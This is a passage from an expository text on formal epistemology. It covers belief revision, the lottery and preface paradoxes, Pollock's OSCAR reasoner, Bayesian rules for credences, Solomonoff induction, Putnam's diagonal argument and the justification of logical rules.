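- **Consistency.** *K* \* *A* is consistent, unless *A* is itself a contradiction.
- **Extensionality.** Logically equivalent propositions lead to the same revision.

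Two further postulates together require that if *B* is consistent with *K* \* *A*, then revising *K* by "*A* and *B*" gives the same result as revising *K* by *A* and then adding *B*.

When Ben learns that his neighbour is mowing the lawn next door, Success requires him to accept it and Consistency requires him to give something up, but the postulates do not determine what. He could stop believing that his neighbour is in Spain, or that nobody can be in two places at once. AGM theorists therefore rank beliefs by how firmly entrenched they are, and Ben gives up the less entrenched ones first. This is another example of Harman's gap between logic and reasoning, since the postulates are principles of logic and consistency, and the ranking has to come from somewhere else.

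AGM also has trouble with undercutting. Suppose Anna believes the cup is red and has no opinion about the lamps. She then learns that the lamps are red. This is consistent with her beliefs, so Vacuity requires her to keep them all, including the belief that the cup is red. Even if she had believed that the lamps were white, the postulates would allow her to keep believing that the cup is red. This happens because a belief set contains Anna's beliefs but not her reasons for them, and the news about the lamps affects only a reason. AGM is more useful as a set of conditions on the outcome of a revision than as a rule for carrying one out. It also assumes a reasoner who believes every consequence of her beliefs and can always tell whether they are consistent, although checking consistency can take a lot of computation.

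### The lottery and the preface

Belief sets that contain all their consequences cause a further problem if high probability is enough for belief. Three principles look reasonable:

- If a proposition is probable enough, a person may believe it.
- If a person may believe several propositions, she may believe whatever follows from them together.
- Nobody may believe a contradiction.

MacFarlane's lottery example, a version of Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, shows that the three principles conflict. In a fair lottery with *n* tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a probability of 1 − 1/*n* of losing. This exceeds a belief threshold of *t* whenever *n* is greater than 1/(1 − *t*), so with a threshold of 0.99, a lottery of 101 tickets is large enough. The first two principles then permit the belief that no ticket will win, which contradicts the known fact that one will. Raising the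 threshold only increases the number of tickets needed, unless the threshold is certainty, in which case people could believe hardly anything.

Makinson devised a companion to it, the paradox of the preface. A careful author believes every claim in her book, but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If it has 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that they are all true is about 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* states the general principle as a theorem. Two claims are less likely to be true together than the first is on its own, unless the first has no chance of being true without the second.

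Kyburg rejects the second principle. On his view, one may believe of each ticket that it will lose and of each claim in the book that it is true, but one may not combine these beliefs. He called the habit of combining them "conjunctivitis". Rejecting the principle deals with both paradoxes, and it lets the author believe, as she seems entitled to, that her book contains some error.

Pollock objects that Kyburg's view would ruin ordinary reasoning, because a deductive rule that needs more than one premise, such as modus ponens, can yield a conclusion less probable than any of its premises. In his example, a pollster interviews 100 people and records that 79 of them prefer product A. If each record has an independent probability of 0.99 of being right, the probability that all of them are right is only 0.37, so on Kyburg's view she could not report her own total. Pollock thinks this is absurd,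 but a pollster who gets one answer in a hundred wrong should expect about one mistake in her data and be unsure whether the total is exactly 79. People trust such totals because they think the records are far more accurate than that. Kyburg's view still has the drawback that people must keep track of probabilities whenever they combine many premises.

Pollock instead rejects the first principle. For him, high probability is a defeasible reason for belief, and in the lottery the reasons defeat each other, which is called collective defeat. Ticket 1 is very unlikely to win, which is a reason to think it will lose. But every other ticket will probably lose too, and one ticket must win, which is a reason to think ticket 1 will win. The same is true of every ticket, so one should not believe that any particular ticket will lose, only that it is very unlikely to win.

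He also uses betting to argue that we are not justified in believing that a lottery ticket will lose. A ticket that costs a dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion dollars is worth buying, but someone who justifiably believed it would lose would have no reason to buy it, whatever the prize. This argument seems to rule out too many ordinary beliefs. Most people believe that their front door is locked but would not stake their lives on it for a small reward, so believing something need not mean ignoring the chance that it is false.

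Rejecting the first principle also creates a puzzle about how anyone can know that there is a lottery. Suppose the only evidence for it is a newspaper article. If all the tickets lost, the article would be wrong, so the reasons to think that each ticket will lose add up to a reason to distrust the article. In every labelling that Pollock's procedure permits, exactly one of the conclusions of the form "this ticket will lose" is defeated. "All the tickets will lose" is therefore always defeated, and the article is always undefeated.

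Pollock treats the preface differently. If every other ticket has lost, the remaining ticket must win. But if every other claim in a book is true, that does not make the remaining claim likely to be false, and may even support it. He argues that this undercuts the reason for thinking the book contains a mistake. The author may then believe each claim and also believe that her book has no mistakes.

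If colour vision is 99.9 per cent reliable, at least one of 10,000 independent colour judgments is almost certainly wrong, and the sceptical conclusion that all of them are therefore unjustified would be disastrous. But Pollock's solution goes too far the other way. An author whose ten earlier books all contained mistakes, despite equal care, has excellent evidence that the eleventh does too. Kyburg's verdict on the preface seems better, even for people who prefer Pollock's verdict on the lottery, though it means accepting that a person can reasonably hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Another response is to replace outright belief with a credence in each proposition, which lets the author be confident of each claim and doubtful about the whole book.

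### OSCAR

Pollock turned his theory into a computer program, OSCAR. According to *Oscar* (2008), the program is based on the idea that a generally intelligent agent must be able to function while ignorant of most facts. Pollock explains in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* that the program receives perceptual inputs and questions the agent needs answered. It reasons forwards from the inputs and backwards from the questions until the two meet, and stores every inference in an inference graph. It then labels the graph and treats the undefeated conclusions as its beliefs.

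One of the program's rules is a version of Observation, and another lets it infer that something is so from a high probability that it is. A third, temporal projection, lets it infer that what was true a moment ago is still true. People rely on this rule constantly. Someone who compares two clock towers cannot look at both at once, so she has to assume that the first clock has not jumped while she turns to the second. Pollock argues that people could not have learned this rule from scratch through experience. To learn that objects tend to keep their properties, a person would have to recognise the same objects later, which she does largely by assuming that they have kept their properties.

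The assumption weakens with time. If ρ is the probability that something true now is still true one moment later, then on simplifying assumptions the probability that it is true after Δt moments is

½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½.

With ρ = 0.99 this is about 0.91 after ten moments and 0.57 after a hundred, and it goes on falling towards one half.

Writing the defeaters turned out to be as important as writing the rules. If a neighbour's white house was painted blue yesterday, temporal projection supports concluding both that it will be white tomorrow and that it will be blue. Pollock had to add a defeater for cases in which the earlier state has already ended. A more famous example is the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott presented in the 1980s. Someone loads a gun, points it at Jones, who is alive, and later fires. Temporal projection supports the conclusion that the gun is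 still loaded when it is fired, so Jones dies. It equally supports the conclusion that Jones is still alive afterwards, which would mean the gun was not loaded. OSCAR reaches the right conclusion, that Jones dies, only because Pollock added a defeater that gives causal knowledge priority over the assumption that things stay the same.

These examples support the earlier suspicion that short rules leave most of an epistemic system unspecified. OSCAR's rules are also hard to evaluate. Pollock thinks that ordinary benchmarks don't suit defeasible reasoning, because no two systems would encode a problem in the same way. He reports a test of deduction instead, in which OSCAR failed to solve 3 of 163 logic problems and OTTER, a respected program for proving theorems, failed to solve 16.

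### Acting before the reasoning ends

A program that only deduces can wait for a proof before accepting a conclusion, but in a sufficiently rich language OSCAR cannot wait until it has established that a conclusion is undefeated. Raymond Reiter and David Israel pointed out why in 1980.

The relevant language is first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some" things. A program can list all its theorems by generating every possible proof in turn. The list never ends, but every theorem eventually appears on it, and nothing else does. A result of the logician Alonzo Church implies that no program can list the sentences that are not theorems. A program searching for a proof of such a sentence may run forever without establishing that none exists.

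A defeasible reason to believe *P* is defeated if "not *P*" is a theorem of logic. So a reasoner can't be certain that *P* is undefeated until it has established that "not *P*" is not a theorem. If a program could list exactly the undefeated conclusions in all such cases, it could also list exactly the sentences that are not theorems, which Church's result rules out. A program must therefore either wait for certainty and never accept some conclusions that it should accept, or accept conclusions without waiting and sometimes have to withdraw them.

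Many designers avoided the problem by restricting their programs to much weaker languages, in which a program can always find out whether a sentence is a theorem. Pollock chose to let OSCAR make mistakes. It accepts conclusions provisionally and withdraws them if it finds a defeater. This requires two different standards, which he calls justification and warrant:

- A belief is **justified** now if it is undefeated given all the reasoning that the reasoner has done so far.
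- A proposition is **warranted** if it would be undefeated after all the relevant reasoning that the reasoner could possibly do from her present evidence.

A justified belief can thus lose its justification without any new evidence. Suppose Ben accepts invitations to a party and a concert, and believes that he can go to both. He then works out from dates he already knew that they are on the same evening. His belief was justified until then, but it was never warranted, because it would not remain at the end of all reasoning. The distinction between justification and warrant also gives some use to the coherence theory, which Pollock rejected because no reasoner could check its condition. That condition might still hold for warranted beliefs.

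Pollock requires a good program to approach warrant in the limit. For each proposition, the program must eventually reach a stage from which the proposition stays justified if it is warranted and stays unjustified if it is not. He shows that this is possible if the rules meet certain technical conditions. The guarantee is weak, though, because it sets no limit on how long this takes, and the program has no indication that it has reached the final stage for any particular conclusion.

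An agent has to act in the meantime, so OSCAR acts on its currently justified beliefs. Pollock compares the resulting mistakes to those people make when they haven't yet seen some piece of evidence, and he does not consider them irrational. This is convincing if the agent had no time to think further, but less so if it had time and didn't use it. If Ben suspects that the dates clash and avoids working it out, his inference graph contains no argument against his belief, so the belief is still justified by Pollock's definition. A full account of what Ben ought to believe also has to cover which reasoning he ought to do.

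## Rules for degrees of belief

Credences suit the author who doubts her own book, because she can have a high credence in each of its claims without having to believe that all of them are true. Rules for credences must specify which credences fit together at one time and how they should change with new evidence. The usual rules come from probability theory, and philosophers who accept them call themselves Bayesians, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes.

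### Coherence

Let *p*(*A*) be a person's credence in the proposition *A*. Her credences are coherent if they obey the three axioms of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in *Formal Epistemology*:

- *p*(*A*) is never below 0 or above 1.
- If *A* is a tautology, which means that logic alone makes it true, then *p*(*A*) = 1.
- If *A* and *B* are logically incompatible, then *p*(*A* or *B*) = *p*(*A*) + *p*(*B*).

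"It is snowing or it is not snowing" is a tautology, and its two halves are incompatible, so the probability axioms require Anna's credences in the two halves to add up to 1. If she has a credence of 0.8 in snow, she must have 0.2 in no snow. The axioms also forbid her to be more confident of a proposition than of anything it entails. But they don't determine how confident she should be of snow, since 0.8 and 0.001 are equally coherent. They require her to be certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved yet, so no actual person is fully coherent.

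A conditional credence is a credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The definition, for any *E* with a credence above 0, is

*p*(*H* | *E*) = *p*(*H* and *E*) / *p*(*E*).

For example, a card from a full pack has a probability of 1/4 of being a heart and 1/2 of being red, so the probability that it is a heart given that it is red is 1/2.

### Conditionalization

The Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. If a person learns *E* and nothing else, her new credence in *H* should be her old credence in *H* given *E*. The old credence in *H* is her prior and the new one is her posterior. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional credence, relates the two:

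*p*(*H* | *E*) = *p*(*H*) × *p*(*E* | *H*) / *p*(*E*).

Suppose Ben takes a test for a disease that 1 per cent of people like him have. The test is positive for 90 per cent of people with the disease and for 9 per cent of people without it. His result is positive.

1. Before the test, his credence that he has the disease and will test positive should be 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
2. His credence that he is healthy and will test positive should be 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891.
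3. His total credence in a positive result should therefore be 0.009 + 0.0891 = 0.0981.
4. After the positive result, his credence that he has the disease should be 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9.2 per cent.

This number is much lower than many people expect because most positive results are false alarms. Among 10,000 people like Ben, 90 who have the disease and 891 who don't would test positive. A second positive result would raise his credence to about 50 per cent if the two tests' errors are independent.

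The positive result multiplies Ben's credence by *p*(*E* | *H*) / *p*(*E*), which is about 9. This factor is large when the hypothesis makes the evidence likely and the evidence was otherwise unexpected. The physicist Poisson derided the wave theory of light because it implied that certain shadows should have a bright spot at their centre, where nobody had ever seen one. When observers found the spot, they had strong evidence for the theory.

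Conditionalization also reproduces undercutting. Suppose Anna thinks that half the cups in the shop are red, and has a credence of 0.1 that red lamps are lighting the shelf. In white light only the red cups look red to her, but in red light they all do. When she sees a cup that looks red, her credence that it is red should rise from 0.5 to about 0.91. If she then learns that the lamps are red, it should fall back to 0.5, because the cup would have looked red whatever its colour. This follows from her conditional credences, whereas Pollock had to write the defeater as a separate rule. However, she needs a credence for every combination of colour, lamps and appearance. The number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no question, and the calculation can become hard even in finite problems.

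### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Conditionalizing on *E* raises the credence in *E* to 1, and no later conditionalization can lower it. If Anna conditionalizes on the lamps being red, the manager's later remark that the assistant was only guessing cannot reduce her confidence that they are red. She could avoid this by conditionalizing only on the fact that the assistant said they were red. Often, though, a person cannot state any proposition that her experience has made certain.

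Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. Suppose an experience changes a person's credence in *E* to some number *q*, which may be less than 1. Her new credence in *H* should then be

*q* × *p*(*H* | *E*) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(*H* | not *E*).

If Ben reads his test strip in dim light and has a credence of 0.8 that it is positive, his credence that he has the disease should be 0.8 × 0.092 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 7.4 per cent. When *q* is 1, Jeffrey's rule is the same as conditionalization. The rule assumes that the experience leaves the conditional credences unchanged, so it would not apply if reading the strip in dim light also made Ben doubt the quality of the test.

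Jeffrey's rule does not determine *q*. If one glance at the strip leaves Ben with a credence of 0.8 and another with 0.6, his final credence depends on which glance came last. A defender can reply, it seems rightly, that the second number should already take account of the first glance, but then some of the reasoning has happened before the rule applies. Both rules resemble Boghossian's transmission rules, since they pass on changes in credence but don't determine how an experience produces the first change.

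### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back exactly one dollar. The general argument has four steps:

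1. A person with a credence of *x* in a proposition should consider *x* dollars a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a bet that pays one dollar if the proposition is true.
2. If her credences break the axioms, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her from bets whose prices she considers fair.
3. If her credences obey the axioms, no bookmaker can do this.
4. It is irrational to have credences that make a guaranteed loss look fair, so rational credences obey the axioms.

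The second step is simple to prove for the third axiom. Suppose *A* and *B* are incompatible, and Anna's credence in "*A* or *B*" is lower than the sum of her credences in *A* and in *B*. The bookmaker sells her separate bets on *A* and on *B*, and buys from her a bet on "*A* or *B*". Whatever happens, the payouts cancel out, but she has paid more for the two bets than she received for the third. If her credence in "*A* or *B*" is too high instead, the bookmaker reverses every bet.

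A similar argument supports conditionalization. Suppose Ben's credence that he has the disease given a positive result is 0.0917, but he plans to raise his credence to 0.5 if he tests positive. Before the test, he sells the bookmaker a bet for $9.17 that pays $100 if he has the disease, and they agree to cancel it if the result is negative. He also buys a bet from the bookmaker for $1.96 that pays $20 if the result is positive. If it is positive, Ben buys back the first bet for $50, which he now considers fair, and loses about $23 overall. If the result is negative, he loses $1.96.

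The main objection is that these losses are practical, while the argument is supposed to be about belief. Anna can refuse to bet, or might never meet a bookmaker, and what she would lose by betting seems to have little to do with whether the evidence supports her credences. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal an existing inconsistency. Anna values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20 when it is offered as two bets, and at a dollar when it is offered directly. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values, which is close to what the third axiom requires, so someone who doubted the axiom could doubt this assumption too.

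### The accuracy argument

James Joyce published an argument in 1998 that does not depend on betting. It starts from the idea that credences should be accurate, meaning close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances from those values. If it rains, Anna's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have an inaccuracy of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have an inaccuracy of 0.5 in both cases, so they would be more accurate whatever the weather.

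The argument generalises this example:

1. A person's credences should be as accurate as possible, and the Brier score or a similar measure shows how accurate they are.
2. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.
3. No coherent set has a rival of this kind.
4. It is irrational to have credences that are certain to be less accurate than an available alternative when that alternative does not have the same defect. Rational credences are therefore coherent.

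The mathematical claim is easier to see on a diagram with Anna's credence in rain on one axis and her credence in no rain on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and her coherent options are the points on the straight line between them. Her actual credences, (0.6, 0.6), are off the line. Moving to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), brings her closer to both possible truths.

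The usual objection is that the argument depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If we add up the distances instead of their squares, Anna's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total inaccuracy of 1, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so she gains nothing by becoming coherent. With three possibilities of which exactly one is true, incoherent credences can even be more accurate than coherent ones. A credence of 1/3 in each has a total inaccuracy of 4/3, while the incoherent credence of 0 in each has a total inaccuracy of 1, whichever possibility is true.

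Defenders therefore need a reason to reject plain distance as a measure of accuracy. They usually argue that a good measure should never lead a person with coherent credences to expect other credences to be more accurate than her own. For example, if she knows that a fair three-way lottery will settle the matter, her credence in each outcome should clearly be 1/3. The example is convincing, but it already assumes that coherent credences can be exactly what the evidence supports. The accuracy argument is therefore better at explaining what is wrong with incoherence than at persuading someone who sees nothing good in coherence.

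### Where the first credences come from

Neither argument shows that Ben's prior should be 1 per cent. With a prior of 20 per cent, the same positive result would have raised his credence to 71 per cent, and with a prior of 50 per cent, to 91 per cent. Ben can base his prior on medical statistics, but relying on them also requires prior credences about samples and populations. If we trace the reasoning back far enough, we reach credences that do not come from conditionalizing on anything.

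Subjective Bayesians hold that a person's prior expresses her assumptions about how the observed relates to the unobserved, and that nothing could justify these assumptions absolutely. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this the establishment view among Bayesians and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. In its most radical form, the view permits a person to start with any credence in any proposition that logic does not settle.

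Boghossian objects that this permission is extremely implausible, because it would make the craziest beliefs justified. Nora, for example, bet all her money on a hunch about roulette. Suppose that before she ever saw a roulette wheel, her credence that 36 would come up, given a hunch about 36, was 0.99. Her credences were coherent, and she conditionalized correctly when the hunch came. If every coherent prior is permissible, her confidence is justified.

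Subjective Bayesians can reply that evidence gradually removes the differences between priors. After three positive tests with independent errors, someone who started at 1 per cent should be at 91 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should be at 99.9 per cent. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962 for people who agree about which events have a probability above 0. But the theorem only covers the long run. However many bets Nora has lost, some coherent prior would leave her still confident, for instance one on which her hunches are certain to start working on the next spin. Boghossian's objection therefore stands, although he leaves it to Bayesians to find the missing restriction.

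Objective Bayesians have looked for principles that determine the prior. The oldest is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the example of a coin whose probability of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. Without further information, a credence of 1/2 in each value seems the only reasonable choice.

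The principle is less helpful when there are many ways to divide up the possibilities. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, spreading credence evenly over that range gives a credence of 1/4 that the probability is below 1/4, but spreading it evenly over the square root of the probability gives 1/2. Similarly, someone who sorts objects into black and not black would start with a credence of 1/2 that the next one is black, but someone who sorts them into black, white and coloured would start with 1/3. Harold Jeffreys found priors that do not depend on the choice of scale, but Hutter notes that the method needs a symmetry in the problem, and there may be no obvious one.

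Even a prior over the possible probabilities has difficulty with general laws. Pierre-Simon Laplace used one to derive a rule of succession: after *k* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success in the next trial is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). He believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so by his rule the probability that it will fail to rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215. But if ornithologists have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, the same prior gives a probability of only about one half that the next 1,000 are all black, and about one in a thousand that the next million are. If there are infinitely many ravens, the probability that they are all black is 0, however many black ones people see.

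This happens because an even spread over infinitely many values gives no credence to any single value, including the value at which every raven is black. Hutter's first remedy is to reserve some credence for that value. If it gets half of the initial credence, then after we observe *n* ravens, all black, the credence that every raven is black is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as scientists would expect. But other special values should also get some credence, such as 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for a fair die. The natural next step is to reserve some credence for every value that a computer program can specify, and more for those with shorter programs.

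### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff extended this idea from single values to all patterns of data. His method, published in 1964 and now called Solomonoff induction, is the most complete attempt so far to fix the prior once and for all. It treats evidence as a sequence of bits (0s and 1s) and assigns a probability to each possible next bit.

The method needs a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Imagine writing a program for it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of *n* bits then has a probability of 2^−*n*, so each extra bit halves its weight. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, writes it as a sum:

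*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^−(length of *s*) over all programs *s* whose output begins with *x*.

The sum leaves out any program that would still print *x* if its last bit were removed, so that nothing is counted twice. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M*(*x* followed by 1)/*M*(*x*), which is ordinary conditionalization. Some programs print *x* and nothing more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1, and Solomonoff rescales them.

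A simplified case with only two programs shows how the weighting works. The data so far are 01010101. A program of 12 bits prints 01 for ever, and a program of 18 bits prints 01010101 and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the longer. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and all further predictions follow the longer one.

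The method can also be described in terms of sources, which are processes that produce bits with definite probabilities, such as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The complexity *K* of a source is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Each source gets a prior weight of 2^−*K*, and the prediction is a mixture, the weighted average of the probabilities the sources give for the next bit. After each bit, conditionalization multiplies each source's weight by the probability the source gave that bit, then rescales the weights. Solomonoff's mixture and his coin-tossing machine give essentially the same predictor, with priors that differ only by a constant factor.

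### How much error to expect

The mixture includes the true source, provided that a program can compute its probabilities. This gives a limit on the total error. Take the difference at each step between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares over the whole infinite sequence. Hutter (2000), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the known result that the expected total is less than

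(ln 2 / 2) × *K*(true source).

Some versions add a constant that does not depend on the amount of data. The proof has three steps:

1. The mixture contains the true source with weight 2^−*K*. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence is therefore at least 2^−*K* times the true probability.
2. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the mixture's probability is thus never more than *K* ln 2, however long the sequence.
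3. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of one term per bit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error for that bit. The total squared error is therefore at most half of *K* ln 2.

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the limit is about 35, which is small for a total over an infinite sequence. Each prediction that is wrong by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is less than about 3,500.

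Solomonoff considers this a very powerful result and infers from it that the errors in the individual bits shrink faster than 1/*n*. That is true only on the whole. Hutter points out that a limit on the total error does not guarantee that the next prediction will be accurate. He also notes that, after a long run of ones, the method assigns a higher probability to a 0 whenever the number of bits so far has a short description. If it were used to predict sunrises, it would assign a higher probability to the sun not rising on day 2²⁰ than on an ordinary day nearby.

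The limit also depends on the source being computable. Sterkenburg argues that this is still a substantial assumption about the world and is hard to assess. He therefore also considers a defence that doesn't need it. Each predictor incurs a loss of −log₂ *q* for every bit, where *q* is the probability it gave to the bit that came, so a prediction of one half gives a loss of 1. Over any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a computable predictor with a weight of 2^−100 by at most 100. If some computable method can predict a sequence well, the mixture will eventually do about as well.

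### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a text depends on the language. The choice of machine has a limited effect in the long run, because any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program. Changing machines can therefore lengthen the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. With a translator of 1,000 bits, a source that had a complexity of 100 bits on the old machine has a complexity of at most 1,100 bits on the new one, and the limit on the total error rises from 35 to about 380.

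Long-run guarantees are again not enough, because people have to predict from the data they have. Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. Sterkenburg adds that the probabilities two universal machines assign to the same sequence can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. One can even build a universal machine on which "Nora's hunches are right" has a one-bit program and all the usual theories of roulette have enormously long ones. This machine would satisfy the same theorems as any other universal machine.

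Solomonoff regards this freedom as useful. A researcher can build what she already knows into the machine by giving short codes to concepts she expects to need. Hutter suggests putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, which makes the sequence long enough for "reasonable" machines to give similar predictions. Both proposals make sense in practice, but they require a judgment about which machines are reasonable, which brings back the problem of priors. Sterkenburg notes that choosing a machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture, and he thinks arguments for one machine over another look very much like arguments for particular assumptions about the world. Solomonoff induction still allows Nora's prior, although it excludes priors that give any computable pattern zero credence.

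### Why nobody can compute the predictions

Calculating *M*(*x*) requires knowing which programs print output that begins with *x*. The obvious method is to run all programs, a few steps of each at a time, and add a program's weight to the total once its output begins with *x*. But some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print the rest of *x* later. The running total therefore approaches *M*(*x*) from below, but there is no general way to tell how far below it still is.

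Predictions are even harder to calculate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals. The estimate can rise or fall as the calculation continues, so it is not even a lower limit. OSCAR's provisional beliefs similarly approach warrant without any signal that they have reached it. Anyone using Solomonoff's method has to stop the calculation at some point and accept the current estimate. If a definite procedure determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and every computable predictor has a weakness that Solomonoff's ideal lacks.

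### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam found this weakness in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam proved that no machine can meet both conditions.

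In its simple modern form, the proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence against it. At each step, work out the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1. If it is one half or less, make the next bit 1, and otherwise make it 0. Laplace's rule of succession, with 1 as a success, gives the following start:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
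| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

If a sequence runs 101010 and so on forever, a child would soon see the pattern. But Laplace's rule uses only the numbers of ones and zeros so far, not their order, so the probability it gives that the next digit is a one stays close to one half.

The same construction works against any computable predictor. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and write down the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step and the total grows without limit. Adding a rule for this sequence creates a new predictor, which fails on another sequence built the same way. People may never encounter such a sequence, and some predictors may do well on all the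 data people care about.

Solomonoff's mixture escapes Putnam's diagonal argument only because the mixture is not computable. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous by admitting distributions that a program can approximate from below, and this class contains a universal distribution. But Sterkenburg shows, by a variant of Putnam's construction, that the predictions from this distribution cannot be approximated in the same way. Weakening the requirement further does not help, because the diagonal argument applies again to each weaker requirement.

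Solomonoff and Hutter nevertheless regard the method as a gold standard that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this advice is useful, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Moreover, no approximation keeps the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks it more helpful to ask which assumptions a method builds in and what kinds of data they suit.

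## How the rules themselves are justified

Sterkenburg recommends that reasoners ask which assumptions their methods build in. They can also ask what entitles them to make those assumptions. The same question applies to the simplest rules. Anna used Observation, Induction and Modus Ponens to work out that she would miss the start of her class, and her conclusion was only as well justified as those rules. Any argument in defense of a rule must itself rely on rules.

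### Carroll's Tortoise

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles wants him to accept conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise replies that he does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down this conditional as premise C, and the Tortoise accepts it. But he has still not accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so Achilles adds that as premise D. Months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and still has not accepted Z. He agrees to every premise but never infers anything from them. A reasoner therefore needs at least one rule that she follows without first adding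 it to her premises.

Perhaps a thinker who uses a rule must be able to know that it is valid, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. In his part of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian argues that this requirement is circular. In his example, he reads that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees that today is the 20th and concludes, by modus ponens, that she is playing. Suppose he is justified only if he can know that this inference is valid, and that he knows this because all inferences of its form are valid. To apply that general fact, he has to reason that his inference has this form and is therefore valid. This reasoning also uses modus ponens, so he must already be able to use the rule justifiably.

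The philosopher Laurence BonJour thinks people can see directly that an inference is valid, by what he calls rational insight. Boghossian answers that nobody has explained how such insight works. Even if it exists, the reasoner still has to get from "this inference is valid" to "I am justified in believing its conclusion", which looks like another inference. Crispin Wright points out that one could avoid this by saying that the insight justifies the conclusion directly, as the sight of a blue sky justifies the belief that it is blue. This stops the regress, but only by treating inference as a kind of perception.

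### Rules that support themselves

A reasoner might start with rules she has not argued for and later use those same rules to argue for them. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, calls such arguments rule-circular. For example, suppose that *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" are both true. By the definition of "if" in logic, if both are true, then *Q* is true. So *Q* is true. This argument seems to show that modus ponens is valid, but its last step uses modus ponens.

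The argument does not include its conclusion among its premises, so it is better than plain circular reasoning, which can prove anything. But it cannot persuade anyone who doubts modus ponens, and bad rules can support themselves in the same way.

Most people would defend induction by saying that it has worked before and so should go on working, but this defence uses induction to justify induction. Counter-induction, the rule of expecting whatever has happened least often so far, can be defended in the same circular way. A hypothetical commuter, Vic, follows this rule. His bus has always come on time, so on each of the last 200 mornings he has expected it to be late and been wrong. When a friend asks why he still trusts his rule, Vic answers that it has always failed before, so it should work next time.

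W. V. Quine suggested that scientists could use experience to test logic along with their theories, by choosing the combination of theory and logic that best predicts what they observe. Boghossian replies that they would need logic to make the comparison. For instance, they would have to reason that the best combination is the one that predicts certain observations, that a particular combination predicts them, and that this combination is therefore the best. Such a test might settle a dispute about one unusual law of logic, but it could not independently support all the basic ones.

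It is also hard to accept that nothing justifies logic, because that conclusion comes from a deductive argument. If it were true, nobody would be justified in believing it. Boghossian concludes that some rule-circular arguments must be good, and that the task is to distinguish them from arguments like Vic's.

### Relativism about justification

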